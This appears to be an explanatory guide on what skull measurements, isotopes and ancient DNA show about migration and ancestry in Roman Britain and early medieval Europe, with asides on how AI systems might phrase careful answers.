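In the example this gives (0.114 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2 per cent, which is correct. But if the team believed its false-alarm rate was 8 per cent, the result would be 4.7 per cent, and if it believed the rate was 11 per cent, the result would be 0.6 per cent. Nobody has tested these methods on a large set of Roman Britons whose ancestry was already known, so the team's estimate of the false-alarm rate could easily be off by that much. An AI system that reports what share of a cemetery had African ancestry "based on skull shape" should treat that share as very uncertain. A better use of the flags is to choose which skeletons to test for DNA.

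### Ancient DNA

The best source of old DNA is usually the petrous bone, the dense bone around the inner ear. A laboratory drills out a little powder, extracts the DNA and reads the short fragments that survive. It checks that the fragments have the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA, and estimates how much of the DNA came from modern people who handled the bones. For the York genomes, Martiniano and colleagues estimated this contamination at under 2 per cent.

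*Coverage* is the average number of times the laboratory has read each position in the genome. The York genomes had coverage of about one. If the reads fall at random, that leaves more than a third of positions unread and most of the others read only once or twice. This is too little to be sure of any one gene, but ancestry estimates average over many positions, and Martiniano and colleagues used between 210,000 and 400,000 per person. They compared these with the same positions in 780 living people from Europe, North Africa, West Asia and the Middle East, and looked for the closest matches.

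They also tested part of their method on living people of known origin. It placed only 39 per cent of the Middle Eastern people in the Middle East, confusing many with Cypriots, Sardinians and Druze, but never placed one in northern Europe. It wrongly placed only three people in the Middle East, and they came from Iran, Tunisia and Morocco. So the York man's ancestors almost certainly came from in or near the Middle East, but the test can't show whether he was Syrian, Jordanian or something else.

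The method was much less reliable for Britain. About half of the living people it assigned to the British Isles actually came from elsewhere, most often France or Norway. A geneticist using it would easily identify a Syrian in Roman York but could mistake a Gaul for a Briton. The evidence from the other six York men, whose closest matches were Welsh, is stronger together than individually because modern populations ranked in nearly the same order for all six.

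Newer methods can distinguish more closely related populations. Twigstats, developed by geneticists led by the Francis Crick Institute, focuses on the more recent branches of genetic family trees. Hilts and Preedy report that researchers used it to trace a quarter of another York man's ancestry to early Iron Age Scandinavia. That quarter could have come from one Scandinavian grandparent or from several more distant ancestors. The share of Roman Britons reported to have "detectable" foreign ancestry therefore depends partly on how finely the team's method can distinguish populations.

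Even a perfect test will probably miss a rare group if the sample is small. If 2 per cent of a population belongs to a group, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of them is 0.98 to the power *n*. For seven genomes, that is 87 per cent. For 200, about the number of Roman-period genomes in the Silva team's preprint, it falls to 2 per cent. A group that made up one person in a thousand would still be absent from a sample of 200 about 82 per cent of the time.

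These sums assume that researchers choose people at random, which they can't. The York genomes came from a cemetery of mostly adult men, over half of them decapitated, who may have been soldiers or gladiators. Many families in the first two centuries of Roman rule cremated their dead, and cremation destroys DNA. An ancestor's share of the genome also shrinks quickly with each generation. A great-great-grandparent contributes about 6 per cent of a person's genome on average, and an ancestor a few generations further back may contribute too little to find.

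### Skin colour and Cheddar Man

Predicting appearance from ancient DNA is harder than estimating ancestry because it depends on a few dozen specific positions in the genome, and the laboratory may fail to read some of them. A statistical model built from living people whose colouring is known converts the variants at those positions into a probability for each colour. Martiniano and colleagues used modern reference genomes to fill gaps in their data. They predicted brown eyes and dark hair for most of the York men, and blue eyes and blond hair for one, but did not predict skin colour.

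Cheddar Man is the best-known British case in which scientists predicted skin colour from ancient DNA. He lived about 10,000 years ago, and workmen found his skeleton in a Somerset cave in 1903. In February 2018 the Natural History Museum, University College London and Channel 4 presented a model of his head with dark brown skin, curly dark hair and blue eyes, and newspapers announced that the first Britons were black. In the scientific paper, Selina Brace of the museum and her colleagues were a little less definite. They predicted that his skin was dark or "dark to black", the two darkest categories on the test's five-point scale.

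Good evidence supported the prediction. Most hunter-gatherers in western Europe at that time lacked two gene variants that do much to lighten the skin of Europeans today. In 2014, another team had inferred the same combination of dark skin and blue eyes for a man who lived in Spain about 7,000 years ago.

The scientific criticism deserves more attention than the political accusation that the museum darkened Cheddar Man's skin to suit modern tastes. Susan Walsh, a geneticist who helped develop the skin-colour test, told *New Scientist* that the result was his most probable profile given current knowledge, not a simple statement that he was dark-skinned. Brenna Henn, who studies skin colour in southern Africa, had found with colleagues that the well-known pigmentation genes explain only a small part of the variation there, so the test may be missing important variants. Cheddar Man's people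 could have had lighter skin because of variants that are rare or absent today, and no living member of his population exists to check the test against.

Dark skin is still the best-supported estimate, but the model-makers chose the exact shade. The headlines were also wrong to call him "black", which many readers take to mean African, because his DNA linked him to other hunter-gatherers in western Europe. His remains are not evidence about Roman Britain either, since he lived some 8,000 years before the Romans came, and farmers from the continent had largely replaced his people about 4000 BC.

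If someone asks an AI system whether the first Britons were black, it could reply: "You may be thinking of Cheddar Man, who lived in Somerset about 10,000 years ago. He probably had dark skin, judging from his genes, though the prediction is uncertain and nobody knows the exact shade. He was related to other European hunter-gatherers and was not a recent arrival from Africa. He wasn't the first Briton, as people had lived in Britain long before him."

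## Summing up the evidence for Roman Britain

Researchers have used isotopes or ancient DNA to study several hundred people who died in Roman Britain. They found that some were from distant parts of the empire and others from beyond it, and that most of the province's inhabitants descended from Britons who lived there before the conquest. People who argue about Roman Britain tend to cite only one of these findings.

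### Towns and garrisons

The first large project began at the University of Reading in the late 2000s. Hella Eckardt, who later defended the BBC cartoon, and her colleagues studied about 150 individuals, mostly from late Roman cemeteries at towns and military sites such as York, Winchester, Gloucester and Catterick. They measured oxygen and strontium in teeth, and for some skeletons they also compared skull measurements with modern reference groups. They found migrants from both warmer and colder places than Britain. Some were women and children, which was evidence against the old view of Roman migrants as soldiers and officials.

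An earlier excavator of Winchester's Lankhills cemetery had identified a group of graves as those of settlers from the Danube because of how mourners had arranged the graves. Isotope analysis suggested that only some of the people buried there had grown up abroad.

The project's best-known skeleton is the Ivory Bangle Lady, a rich woman from fourth-century York whose grave held bracelets of ivory and jet. Her isotope values suggested that she grew up somewhere warmer or further west than York. This conclusion is fairly secure, though "further west" could mean the west of Britain. The team also inferred from her skull that she had a mixture of black and white ancestry, but this is tentative because it depends on skull measurement.

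The 150 came from towns and forts, where one would expect to find incomers, so they do not represent the province as a whole. The project is good evidence that incomers were present, but it is a poor guide to their share of the population.

The first genomes from Roman Britain also came from York. Besides the man with Middle Eastern ancestry, Martiniano and colleagues sequenced six men who were genetically similar to an Iron Age individual from northern England. These six were closer to today's Welsh than to people now living in Yorkshire. The team took this as evidence that the local population had continued through the Roman conquest and changed later, with the Anglo-Saxon migrations. Six Roman men, with one earlier and one later genome for comparison, were limited evidence for that conclusion, but larger studies have since supported it.

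Speidel, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution genomic history of early medieval Europe*, identified York's other unusual man, whose ancestry was about a quarter Scandinavian. He lived centuries before the Vikings and may have been a soldier or a gladiator. According to ZME Science's *Roman era Britons had Scandinavian DNA long before Viking raids*, the researchers examined more than 1,500 European genomes from the first millennium. The headline refers to "Britons", but this finding concerns only one man. His case shows that some Scandinavian ancestry had reached Britain before the Anglo-Saxon period, so geneticists can no longer assume that all such ancestry in English skeletons arrived later.

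### The countryside

In 2017 archaeologists working ahead of a road scheme near Offord Cluny, in Cambridgeshire, found the remains of a migrant buried alone, with no possessions, in a trackway ditch on a farm. He died between AD 126 and 228. His DNA resembled that of people from the Caucasus and of Sarmatians, Iranian-speaking nomads who lived mainly in what is now southern Russia and Ukraine. He had no traceable British ancestry.

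DNA could not show whether he or his parents had made the journey, so the researchers examined his teeth. *Research reveals man born thousands of miles to the east* (2023) reports that until he was five or six he lived somewhere dry in the east of continental Europe and ate a lot of millet or sorghum. These grains disappeared from his diet as he moved west.

The Roman historian Cassius Dio provides a possible explanation. He writes that in 175 the emperor Marcus Aurelius sent Britain about 5,500 cavalry from a Sarmatian army he had defeated. The dates fit, but the Cambridgeshire man was still a child when he began moving west, so if he came with the cavalry he probably travelled in a soldier's household. The researchers present the deployment as the simplest of several explanations. An AI system would be overclaiming if it called him "a Sarmatian cavalryman", but leaving him out because nobody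 can explain his presence would omit some of the best evidence for long-distance migration in the province.

He also seems to have been exceptional for the area. Christiana Scheib and her colleagues obtained genome-wide data from 52 ancient people in rural Cambridgeshire, from sites covering the Roman occupation. The communities differed little from one another genetically, and the team found no evidence that anyone had come from a distant part of the empire. Even if those 52 were a random sample of the local farming population, up to about 6 per cent of that population could have come from afar without any of them appearing in the sample. Large-scale settlement from afar is therefore unlikely in that part of the countryside, but occasional arrivals like this man remain possible.

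A smaller rural cemetery supports the same conclusion. Archaeology Magazine's *Late Roman Burials Analyzed in Southern England* reports that seven of eight people buried there resembled Iron Age Britons, while one man was closer to populations on the continent. Six of the eight were close relatives, so one in eight is not a reliable estimate for the wider population.

### The preprint of 1,039 genomes

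Until 2026, geneticists studying Roman Britain had to rely on studies of this size. *Genomic history and selection in Roman and early medieval Britain*, a preprint by Marina Silva's team, covers far more people, with 1,039 genomes dating from the Bronze Age to just after the Norman Conquest, most of them from the first millennium AD. The median coverage is 1.4, slightly better than for the York men in the 2016 study. The team filled in missing variants statistically and then reconstructed genealogies, which let them compare people through their more recent shared ancestors.

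Of about 200 people from the Roman period, one in five, or roughly 40, had detectable outside ancestry. If the 200 were a random sample, chance alone would leave the true figure between about 15 and 26 per cent. But the sample was not random, and the choice of cemeteries could easily affect the result more than chance.

James Gerrard, who worried about the number of city burials, gave Metcalfe two further reasons for caution. Archaeologists have investigated the origins of several thousand people from Roman Britain, so 200 is a small addition. Region also matters, because Rome stationed many of its troops in the north and built more of its towns in the east.

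The abstract doesn't divide the 20 per cent by region of origin or type of site, and news coverage adds little. thetimes.gr's *DNA Study of 1,000 Ancient Genomes Reveals Britain's Migration History* places the outside ancestry mostly in towns and military sites but gives no counts. It also reports that genetic relatives at rural sites usually lay within 15 kilometres of each other, while relatives connected with military sites could be up to 50 kilometres apart. So the army seems to have moved British families around as well as bringing in foreigners.

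The archaeologist Silverstein (2026) adds in *Beyond Anglo‑Saxons, Celts and Vikings* that even in the towns most people had overwhelmingly local ancestry. This is compatible with the concentration in towns and forts, since a group can be much more common in York than on a farm and still be a minority in York. None of this shows how many of the 40 had ancestors in Gaul, Germany, Syria or Africa, and an AI system asked for that breakdown should say that the headline figure doesn't include it.

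The preprint had not appeared in a journal by 30 May 2026, when Silverstein wrote. Its peer-review status could change, so a system with access to search should check it before calling the work "unreviewed" or "published".

### How a count of people became a share of DNA

Metcalfe's report for Live Science turned the 20 per cent of individuals into 20 per cent of the "genetic profile", and it made the same change to the Anglo-Saxon figure. The preprint's 70 per cent of individuals in southern Britain became about 70 per cent of people's genetics. The change is easy to miss, probably because the numbers stayed the same.

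If half of the preprint's 20 per cent had entirely foreign ancestry, as the Cambridgeshire man apparently did, and the other half were a quarter foreign, like the York man with his Scandinavian ancestry, outside ancestry would make up only 12.5 per cent of the sample's total ancestry.

The rewording also changes the history. According to the preprint's figure, four in five people in the province had no detectable foreign ancestry. Saying that foreign DNA made up a fifth of people's genetic profile would suggest to a reader that a typical Romano-British farmer had a foreign great-grandparent or two, and that newcomers had married into families throughout the province.

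Metcalfe also reports the archaeologist Duncan Sayer's view that native Britons interbred surprisingly little with people from elsewhere in the empire. That may be right, but neither version of the 20 per cent figure establishes it. To test it, we would need to know how many of the 40 or so individuals had mixed ancestry, which is evidence of intermarriage, and how many were wholly foreign, which is evidence only of migration.

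The same passage also mistakenly calls the outside ancestry "Roman DNA", though it may not be Roman in either man. The Cambridgeshire man may have been born beyond the frontier, and Scandinavia was never part of the empire. "Ancestry from outside Britain" would be accurate for both men.

Historia's *Ce urme genetice ale ocupațiilor lor în Marea Britanie au lăsat romanii* repeats the mistaken claim about the genetic profile in Romanian, and Kiến Thức's *Vì sao đế chế La Mã để lại rất ít dấu ấn* repeats it in Vietnamese. An AI system that searches the web could find the wording in three languages and treat the agreement as confirmation, although the later versions follow the first. Silverstein and thetimes.gr both correctly gave the figure as a share of individuals. The system could settle which version is right by reading one sentence of the abstract, but not by counting pages.

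### Burned bones from Colchester

In November 2026, newspapers reported what sounded like the opposite finding. In *Britain's first Roman capital was a melting pot*, Leatham described a study of 22 people whose ashes were buried in Roman Colchester, which began as a legionary fortress and became the province's first capital.

Cremation ruins tooth enamel as well as DNA, but the petrous bone often survives. Researchers at Durham University worked out how to measure strontium and lead in it. Lead helps because ores from different regions have different isotope ratios, and the Romans used so much lead that some entered their bodies.

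Strontium alone revealed little about people's origins at Colchester. A FutureLearn course shows strontium values for 22 cremations from the town and explains that most people with local values probably were local, but the same values occur in many other parts of Britain and the continent. When the researchers added lead analysis, they identified four migrants to Britain they would otherwise have missed. Three people had values that best fitted a childhood in Mediterranean regions, including parts of what are now Spain, Italy and Lebanon. Others had moved to Colchester from elsewhere in Britain, perhaps Wales, Scotland or the south-west. Most of the 22 had grown up in southern Britain.

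The Colchester Vase, a pot decorated with gladiators and animal hunts, held the remains of one of the Mediterranean migrants. The isotopes support the migration but not the suggestion that this person trained gladiators or paid for their fights, which comes from the decoration. The same kind of inference went wrong with the Southwark girl's ivory leopard.

The coverage exaggerated in small ways. *Study Suggests People Traveled Long Distances to Roman Britain's First Capital* (Saraceni, 2026) repeats a university statement that several of the 22 people grew up thousands of miles away. Lebanon is that far from Colchester, but much of Spain and Italy is within about a thousand miles. Discover's *Ancient Roman Burials Reveal a Diverse Population in Britain's First Roman Capital* says cremation was the dominant rite throughout the Roman period. Glynn Davis, a co-author of the study, made the narrower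 and better claim to the *Times* that archaeologists had been missing the people of the first two centuries.

### Why isotopes and DNA seem to disagree

Readers therefore saw headlines about Roman Britain that reported "few genetic traces" in May 2026 and a "melting pot" in November. The figures behind them are almost the same, since four migrants among 22 people is 18 per cent and the preprint's share with outside ancestry is 20 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the studies counted different things and a sample of 22 would be compatible with anything from about 5 to 40 per cent. But it shows that one headline writer stressed the minority and the other the majority, which created much of the apparent conflict.

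Some of the disagreement is real, and it starts with the methods counting different things. An isotope study would class a woman who moved from Wales to Colchester as an incomer, while a genetic study would class her as an ordinary Briton. If an isotope report gives a single share of "non-locals" that includes both people from abroad and people from the next county, a reader who takes them all for foreigners will overestimate immigration.

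Researchers have also sampled different cemeteries. The Reading project looked mostly at towns and garrisons, while Scheib's team studied rural sites. The gap between a high figure from a York cemetery and a low one from Cambridgeshire therefore mainly reflects differences between the two places.

Cremation removes a large part of the early population from genetic studies. This probably matters a good deal, because the legions that conquered and first garrisoned Britain drew many of their men from Italy, Spain and southern Gaul, while later commanders recruited more of their soldiers locally. The Roman-period genomes therefore likely come disproportionately from later generations, when the army was less foreign. We cannot tell from 22 cremations in one town how much the missing burials would raise the 20 per cent.

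Both methods probably undercount migrants from Gaul, which had exchanged people with Britain long before the conquest. These migrants had the shortest journey, and there may have been many of them.

Temporary residents are also a problem for both methods. Officials and officers often served in Britain for a few years, at the ages when people are least likely to die, and then left. Urbicus governed the province, but his tomb is in Algeria, and any children he had may have grown up outside Britain. This helps to explain why the people named in inscriptions can look more foreign than the people in graves. The cemeteries could show a low share of foreign ancestry even if visitors passed steadily through York and London.

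### Taleb's missing genes

When Taleb asked in 2017 where the sub-Saharan genes had gone, his opponents could offer only the imperfect comparison with the Danes, but a better comparison is now available.

In *West African ancestry in seventh-century England*, Sayer, Gretzinger and colleagues identified two people from early medieval cemeteries, one in Kent and one in Dorset, whose DNA is consistent with recent sub-Saharan ancestry. Live Science's *1,300-year-old skeletons found in England had grandparents from sub-Saharan Africa* puts that ancestry at 20 to 40 per cent. The Kent girl's DNA resembled that of West African groups such as the Yoruba and Mende. Both people were buried in their communities' ordinary cemeteries.

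These two lived more than two centuries after Roman rule ended. Their African forebears may have left the region between the mid-sixth and early seventh centuries, after the Byzantine empire had retaken North Africa. Citing them as evidence about Hadrian's Wall would clearly be overclaiming. But they do undermine Taleb's inference. African ancestry that geneticists can easily recognise was present in seventh-century England, yet surveys of people with long-standing British roots today find very little of it. Its absence in living people therefore can't show that nobody of African descent lived there in the past.

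Modern DNA can put an upper limit on how many people of sub-Saharan descent lived in Roman Britain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of the population were of wholly sub-Saharan descent, that they had as many surviving descendants as everyone else, and that later arrivals replaced three-quarters of the population's ancestry. People with long-standing British roots would now have 2.5 per cent sub-Saharan ancestry on average, and geneticists would have noticed. If the original share was 0.2 per cent, the modern average would be 0.05 per cent, which would be very hard to detect and even harder to distinguish from the effects of later migration. It would be lower still if some of these people were soldiers and merchants who went home or died without children. Taleb's argument is therefore evidence against a large, settled population with many descendants, but it has little force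 against the presence of a few hundred people passing through the forts and ports.

The scarcity of sub-Saharan DNA is even weaker evidence against a large North African presence. As far as their origins are known, most of the Africans known from inscriptions to have been in Britain came from the Roman provinces north of the Sahara. People from those provinces could have been numerous without leaving much sub-Saharan DNA.

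Ancient genomes are a more direct test than modern ones. None of the Roman-period individuals whose DNA results are given above is known to have had sub-Saharan ancestry, and DNA has ruled out the Beachy Head Woman as a possible case. It is unclear from the preprint's abstract whether any of its 200 or so Roman-period people had such ancestry. If none did, the share in the places sampled was probably below 1.5 per cent. The written evidence for a black African in the province includes the story of the Ethiopian soldier who met Severus near the Wall. That story comes from the *Historia Augusta*, a set of imperial biographies that historians regard as full of invention.

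The missing genes Taleb points to make a large and lasting sub-Saharan population very unlikely. But we can't tell from modern DNA whether there were a few such people or some thousands over four centuries.

### What the evidence supports

The following claims are well supported:

- People from elsewhere in the empire and from beyond it lived in Roman Britain. They included women and children.
- Most people in the province descended from its Iron Age population, and this was true in towns as well as on farms.
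- Foreign ancestry was more common in towns and at military sites than in the countryside, although the Cambridgeshire man shows that it was not confined to them.
- People also moved around within Britain, so a newcomer to a Roman town was not necessarily a foreigner.

Specialists dispute, or have reason to doubt:

- whether the preprint's 20 per cent is close to the figure for the whole province
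- the African ancestry of individual skeletons, including the Ivory Bangle Lady, where the identification depends on the skull
- how the Cambridgeshire man came to Britain, and whether the Sarmatian cavalry had anything to do with it.

Nobody yet knows:

- what share of the population was born abroad at any date
- how many migrants came from Gaul and other nearby regions
- how many people of North African or sub-Saharan descent lived in the province
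- how foreign the population was in the first two centuries, when most of the dead were cremated
- how common a family like the one in the BBC's cartoon would have been.

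## Summing up the evidence for medieval Europe

Medieval Europe is harder to sum up than Roman Britain, because the name covers a continent and about a thousand years. Two disputes about its population have reached the general public: how many people crossed the North Sea to Britain after Roman rule ended, and whether people of African or Asian descent lived in Europe in the Middle Ages, and how many. DNA evidence has changed both disputes without favouring one political side. It has strengthened an old account of migration to Britain that nationalists once prized. It has also confirmed that some people of African or Asian descent lived in medieval Europe, which many nationalists deny.

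### Why archaeologists doubted the Anglo-Saxon migration

The traditional account of English origins rests largely on the writings of two monks. In the sixth century, Gildas described Saxon soldiers turning on the Britons who had hired them. In the eighth, Bede named the newcomers as Angles, Saxons and Jutes and said where each had settled. Victorian historians such as Edward Freeman turned these texts into a story in which Germanic invaders killed or drove out most of the Britons in the lowlands.

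Archaeologists at first fitted their finds to this story, treating each type of brooch or pot as the mark of a people. Gustaf Kossinna, a German prehistorian who died in 1931, made this reasoning a doctrine, and the Nazis used it to claim parts of eastern Europe where archaeologists had found objects they called Germanic. After the war, many archaeologists distrusted both the politics and the reasoning. People buy, copy and inherit brooches, so a new fashion in brooches need not mean a new population.

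Bede put Jutes in Kent, but objects from Kentish graves look more like those of Frankish Gaul and southern Germany than those of Denmark. From the 1960s many scholars preferred a model in which small bands of warriors took power and the Britons adopted their culture, as Gretzinger, Sayer and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*. A few doubted that there had been any significant migration.

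Susan Oosthuizen, a landscape historian at Cambridge, made one of the fullest recent cases against mass migration in her book *The Emergence of the English* (2019). She argued that Gildas and Bede were poor witnesses, and that nobody can tell a person's ancestry or sense of identity from a brooch or a type of house. In much of lowland England people went on using the same fields and pastures after Roman rule, and she argued that they also kept up older rights to graze animals in common. Such rights depend on neighbours knowing whose cattle may graze where, so their survival is hard to explain if invaders had replaced the local people. She accepted that people came from the continent, but thought they had joined a society that was already changing for internal reasons.

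### What the DNA showed

Gretzinger and colleagues analysed 460 genomes from medieval north-western Europe, 278 of them from England. Geneticists previously had only eight from early medieval England. To represent the possible sources of ancestry, the team used living northern Germans and Danes for the continent, and living Irish, Scottish and Welsh people for Britain before the migration. A program then estimated which mixture of these two groups best matched each skeleton.

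Continental ancestry averaged about 1 per cent in Iron Age England and 76 per cent in the early medieval skeletons. Using ancient people from England and Lower Saxony as the sources raised the early medieval figure to 86 per cent. Each estimate has a margin of 2 points, but the 10-point gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty. Both are shares of ancestry, whereas the 2026 preprint's figure of over 70 per cent is the share of individuals with any detectable incoming ancestry.

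Ancestry varied widely around the average. At Hatherdene Close, near Cambridge, eight of 17 people had entirely continental ancestry and three had little or none. At Worth Matravers, on the Dorset coast, continental ancestry averaged below 6 per cent.

These results fit badly with the idea of a small warrior elite. The team found no sign that the migrants were mostly men, and men buried with weapons were as likely to have local ancestry as men buried without them. At Updown, in Kent, a man of almost wholly British ancestry lay under a mound with a seax, a heavy single-edged knife. In a cemetery at Dover, the team traced a family whose members had only continental ancestry for at least three generations, until one of the men had two daughters with a woman of wholly British descent. Mourners put brooches and weapons in graves on both sides of the family.

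Relations between people with continental ancestry and people with local ancestry were not equal everywhere. Women with continental ancestry had grave goods more often than women with local ancestry, which could reflect a difference in status. At Apple Down, in Sussex, people with continental ancestry tended to be buried near the middle of the cemetery and others towards its edges.

### What sceptics can still dispute

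It is no longer reasonable to doubt that many migrants settled in eastern England. But the 76 per cent figure covers only the people in these cemeteries, most of which are in the south and east. Britons who buried their dead without objects left graves that are hard to date and easy to overlook, so the share among everyone living in England may have been lower. Cremation could instead have led to an undercount of migrants, because some of the earliest Anglo-Saxon cemeteries consist largely of urns like those of northern Germany, and the remains in them have no usable DNA.

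The pace of migration is also uncertain. Suppose that in every generation one parent in eight had just arrived from the continent, and that everyone mixed freely and had the same number of children. After ten generations, or roughly 280 years, about 74 per cent of the population's ancestry would be continental, even though newcomers were always a minority. Mixing cannot have been as free as this simple model assumes, because 109 of the skeletons had almost purely continental ancestry. But Gretzinger and colleagues describe a movement that began in the later Roman period and continued into the eleventh century. Sayer, who helped lead the work, calls it "mass migration" in SAPIENS's *How Diverse Was Medieval Britain?*. That is a fair description of the total, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that everyone arrived at once.

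DNA also cannot show what these people called themselves or which language they spoke at home. Oosthuizen's argument about grazing rights partly holds up, since newcomers who had children with locals could have learned grazing customs from their in-laws. Her broader claim, that the existing population can account for most of the change, holds up much less well.

The early medieval figure also overstates how much continental ancestry people in England have today. Gretzinger and colleagues estimate that present-day people in England get between 25 and 47 per cent of their ancestry from the early medieval continental group, depending on the region. Another 11 to 57 per cent comes from the population of Iron Age and Roman England, and 14 to 43 per cent resembles the ancestry of people in Iron Age France. Much of this French-like ancestry probably arrived after the main Anglo-Saxon migration.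 An AI system that tells an English user "you are three-quarters Anglo-Saxon" is applying an average for people buried in early medieval cemeteries to a living person.

### A different pattern in southern Germany

Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues found something quite different on the old Roman frontier in southern Germany. Their paper, *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (*Nature*, April 2026), reports 258 new genomes, 112 of them from one cemetery at Altheim in Bavaria.

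The earliest burials at Altheim, from about 414, belong to people of northern European ancestry, although Rome still governed the province. In the traditional account, Germanic peoples crossed the frontier in large numbers as the western empire fell. The team thinks the people buried at Altheim may instead have descended from soldiers or farm workers whom the Romans had settled there. After about 470, when Roman government in the region collapsed, people with different ancestry joined them. Much of the newcomers' ancestry came from the Balkans and Italy, and it resembled that of people buried at Azlburg, a nearby Roman military base. The two groups had children together almost immediately, and by the early seventh century their descendants were genetically similar to people who live in the region now.

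Strontium in the teeth suggests that many of the newcomers had not come far. About 35 per cent of the people living at Altheim around 470 had grown up elsewhere, and by 540 the share had fallen to 7 per cent. Some connections were long-distance, including two probable second cousins buried more than 270 kilometres apart. Blöcher and colleagues conclude that people moved as individuals and in small family groups.

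In AlphaGalileo's *After Rome*, a university press release, Steffen Patzold, a historian on the team, says the genomes confirm that the old picture of large, coordinated migrations is inaccurate. The paper concludes only that large-scale migrations "are not necessary to explain" the pattern after 470, which leaves open whether some took place. People with northern ancestry must also have reached Bavaria earlier, and the Altheim cemetery is weak evidence for how many came, because its first phase represents fewer than 20 people alive at any one time.

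Altheim and the English cemeteries are about equally good evidence, each for its own region. People might dismiss the Anglo-Saxon migration as a nineteenth-century myth if they knew only the Bavarian study, or assume that Germanic settlers had replaced most of the people in Bavaria too if they knew only the English one.

### Two people with West African ancestry

Altheim also provides evidence on the second dispute. One man who lived there in the mid-sixth century had about two-thirds East Asian ancestry, and his DNA links him to people buried at Berel, in modern Kazakhstan. A man of the same period from Wölfersheim, further north, had similar ancestry, but less of it. So at least two people of partly East Asian descent lived in what is now Germany within a century of the fall of the western empire.

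The best evidence for African ancestry in early medieval England is the DNA of the two seventh-century people from Kent and Dorset, which undermined Taleb's argument about missing genes. The Kent girl died at about 11 to 13 and was buried in the cemetery at Updown, near a royal centre. Sayer and colleagues identified her maternal grandmother, aunt and great-grandfather in other graves there. None of them had measurable African ancestry, so hers must have come through her father.

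The girl's 20 to 40 per cent sub-Saharan ancestry is consistent with either one grandparent or two great-grandparents of entirely sub-Saharan descent. One program dated the mixing to about three and a half generations before her, with a margin of error from zero to ten generations.

Researchers have already revised parts of her story. In his SAPIENS essay, Sayer gave her West African share as 33 per cent and described the two women buried near her as sisters, perhaps her aunts. The later paper gives the share as a range and identifies one of the women as her grandmother. Neither change affects the finding that she had recent African ancestry.

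The Dorset man was between 17 and 25 when he died at Worth Matravers. His male line probably came from West Africa and his female line from Europe. Foody, Dulias and colleagues (2025), in *Ancient genomes reveal cosmopolitan ancestry and maternal kinship patterns*, report that he shared a grave with an older, unrelated man of local ancestry, whose head rested on a stone anchor. They suggest the two may have been master and apprentice.

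In Antiquity's *Ancient DNA reveals West African ancestry in early medieval England*, Ceiridwen Edwards, who worked on both studies, describes the two people as "fully integrated into the fabric of daily life". The graves are good evidence that mourners treated them like their neighbours, but how people treated them in life is a further inference. Their appearance is also unknown, and Sayer and colleagues acknowledge that the girl's African ancestry may not have been visible. They also compare the comb in her grave with the pressure on black women today to straighten their hair, but nothing in the grave can be used to test that comparison.

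### From presence to share

Foody and colleagues write that the Worth Matravers burials emphasise "the cosmopolitan nature of England" in this period, but a claim about a whole country needs evidence from more than one cemetery. When they compared the Dorset man with other early medieval people from England, only he and the Updown girl had substantial West African ancestry.

If nobody else among the 278 English individuals in the 2022 study had such ancestry, the two make up about 0.7 per cent of the sample. Even if the sample were random, the true share could lie between roughly 0.1 and 2.6 per cent. Since both people were mostly of European descent, West African ancestry would make up about 0.2 per cent of the sample's total ancestry.

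"Cosmopolitan" is a reasonable word for a country where a girl in Kent could have a West African grandparent and neighbours descended from people in Denmark, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that people of African descent were common.

### The skulls of medieval London

Researchers have made larger claims about fourteenth-century London on weaker evidence. In 2019 Rebecca Redfern and Joseph Hefner published a study of the skulls of 41 people from East Smithfield, an emergency burial ground for victims of the Black Death. *Black Death burials reveal the diversity of London's medieval population* (2019), a summary of their work, describes one man aged 36 to 45 to whom they assigned "Black African/Asian ancestry". He had fractured his wrist and a rib, and both had healed. All 41 people were in roughly the same health.

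Redfern, DeWitte and colleagues (2023) enlarged the sample in *Race, Population Affinity, and Mortality Risk during the Second Plague Pandemic*. They compared 49 plague victims with 96 people who had died of other causes and sorted the skulls by their similarity to modern reference groups.

| | White European | African | Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague burials | 34 | 9 | 6 | 49 |
| Other burials | 87 | 8 | 1 | 96 |

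From these skulls and the ages at death, they calculated that people of estimated African affiliation faced a higher risk of dying from plague.

The team knew of the objections to estimating ancestry from skulls and tried to address some of them. They used only five features, all with some evidence of heritability, and compared the skulls with samples from many parts of the world. But the models were right only about 75 to 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, a cemetery of 145 white Europeans would produce between 29 and 36 wrongly labelled skulls, more than the 24 the team labelled as African or Asian. The error rate for Europeans alone may well be lower than the overall rate, and some of the 17 people classed as African may have had African ancestry, but it is impossible to tell how many from the skulls.

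Classification errors do not easily explain the difference between the plague and non-plague groups, because errors at the same rate in both would tend to make a difference look smaller. Chance might explain it, since the numbers are small. If people classed as African had been equally common in both groups, about six would have appeared among the plague burials, and the team found nine. The contrast is much sharper for skulls classed as Asian, at 12 per cent of plague burials and 1 per cent of the others. If those classifications were correct, London would have had a remarkable number of people of Asian descent in 1350, when most foreigners in the written records came from elsewhere in Europe. It is at least as likely that something about the skulls or the method differed between the groups. The team's main result doesn't address this, because their analysis pooled the Asian and white European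 groups.

The study also compares plague victims from 1348 to 1400 mainly with people who died before 1250 or after 1400. Most of the comparison group came from St Mary Spital, where the team excluded burials from 1250 to 1400 to avoid including plague victims. If London's population changed over time, the share of people with African ancestry could differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to plague.

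Redfern and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings "may reflect" the effects of structural racism. London Museum's *New research finds Black women of African descent more likely to die* describes the higher death rates as "a result of" structural racism. The museum thus presented a proposed explanation of an uncertain difference as a finding. The Past's *Science Notes* is more careful, stating that London "most likely" had a significant percentage of migrants and visitors, some perhaps from Asia and Africa. A hurried reader could still take the significant percentage to be African.

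The team points out that most British excavators have not recorded ancestry, so the lack of reported African skeletons is poor evidence that medieval London was entirely white. However, this does not help us estimate how many Londoners were not white.

DNA from the same skeletons would be a much better test. Laboratories have recovered DNA of the plague bacterium from both plague sites, so some human DNA has probably survived there too. An AI system that can search should look for human DNA results before it relies on the skulls.

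### Written records

Tax records often give a Londoner's place of origin, nationality and occupation, and Redfern notes that some list people from as far away as India. Research cited by Redfern and colleagues in 2023 found nearly 18,000 foreigners in London in records from 1336 to 1584. The records do not include skin colour. A merchant listed as Italian could have had African ancestry, and so could his servant, since slave markets in Italy and southern Spain sold people from Africa as well as from eastern Europe.

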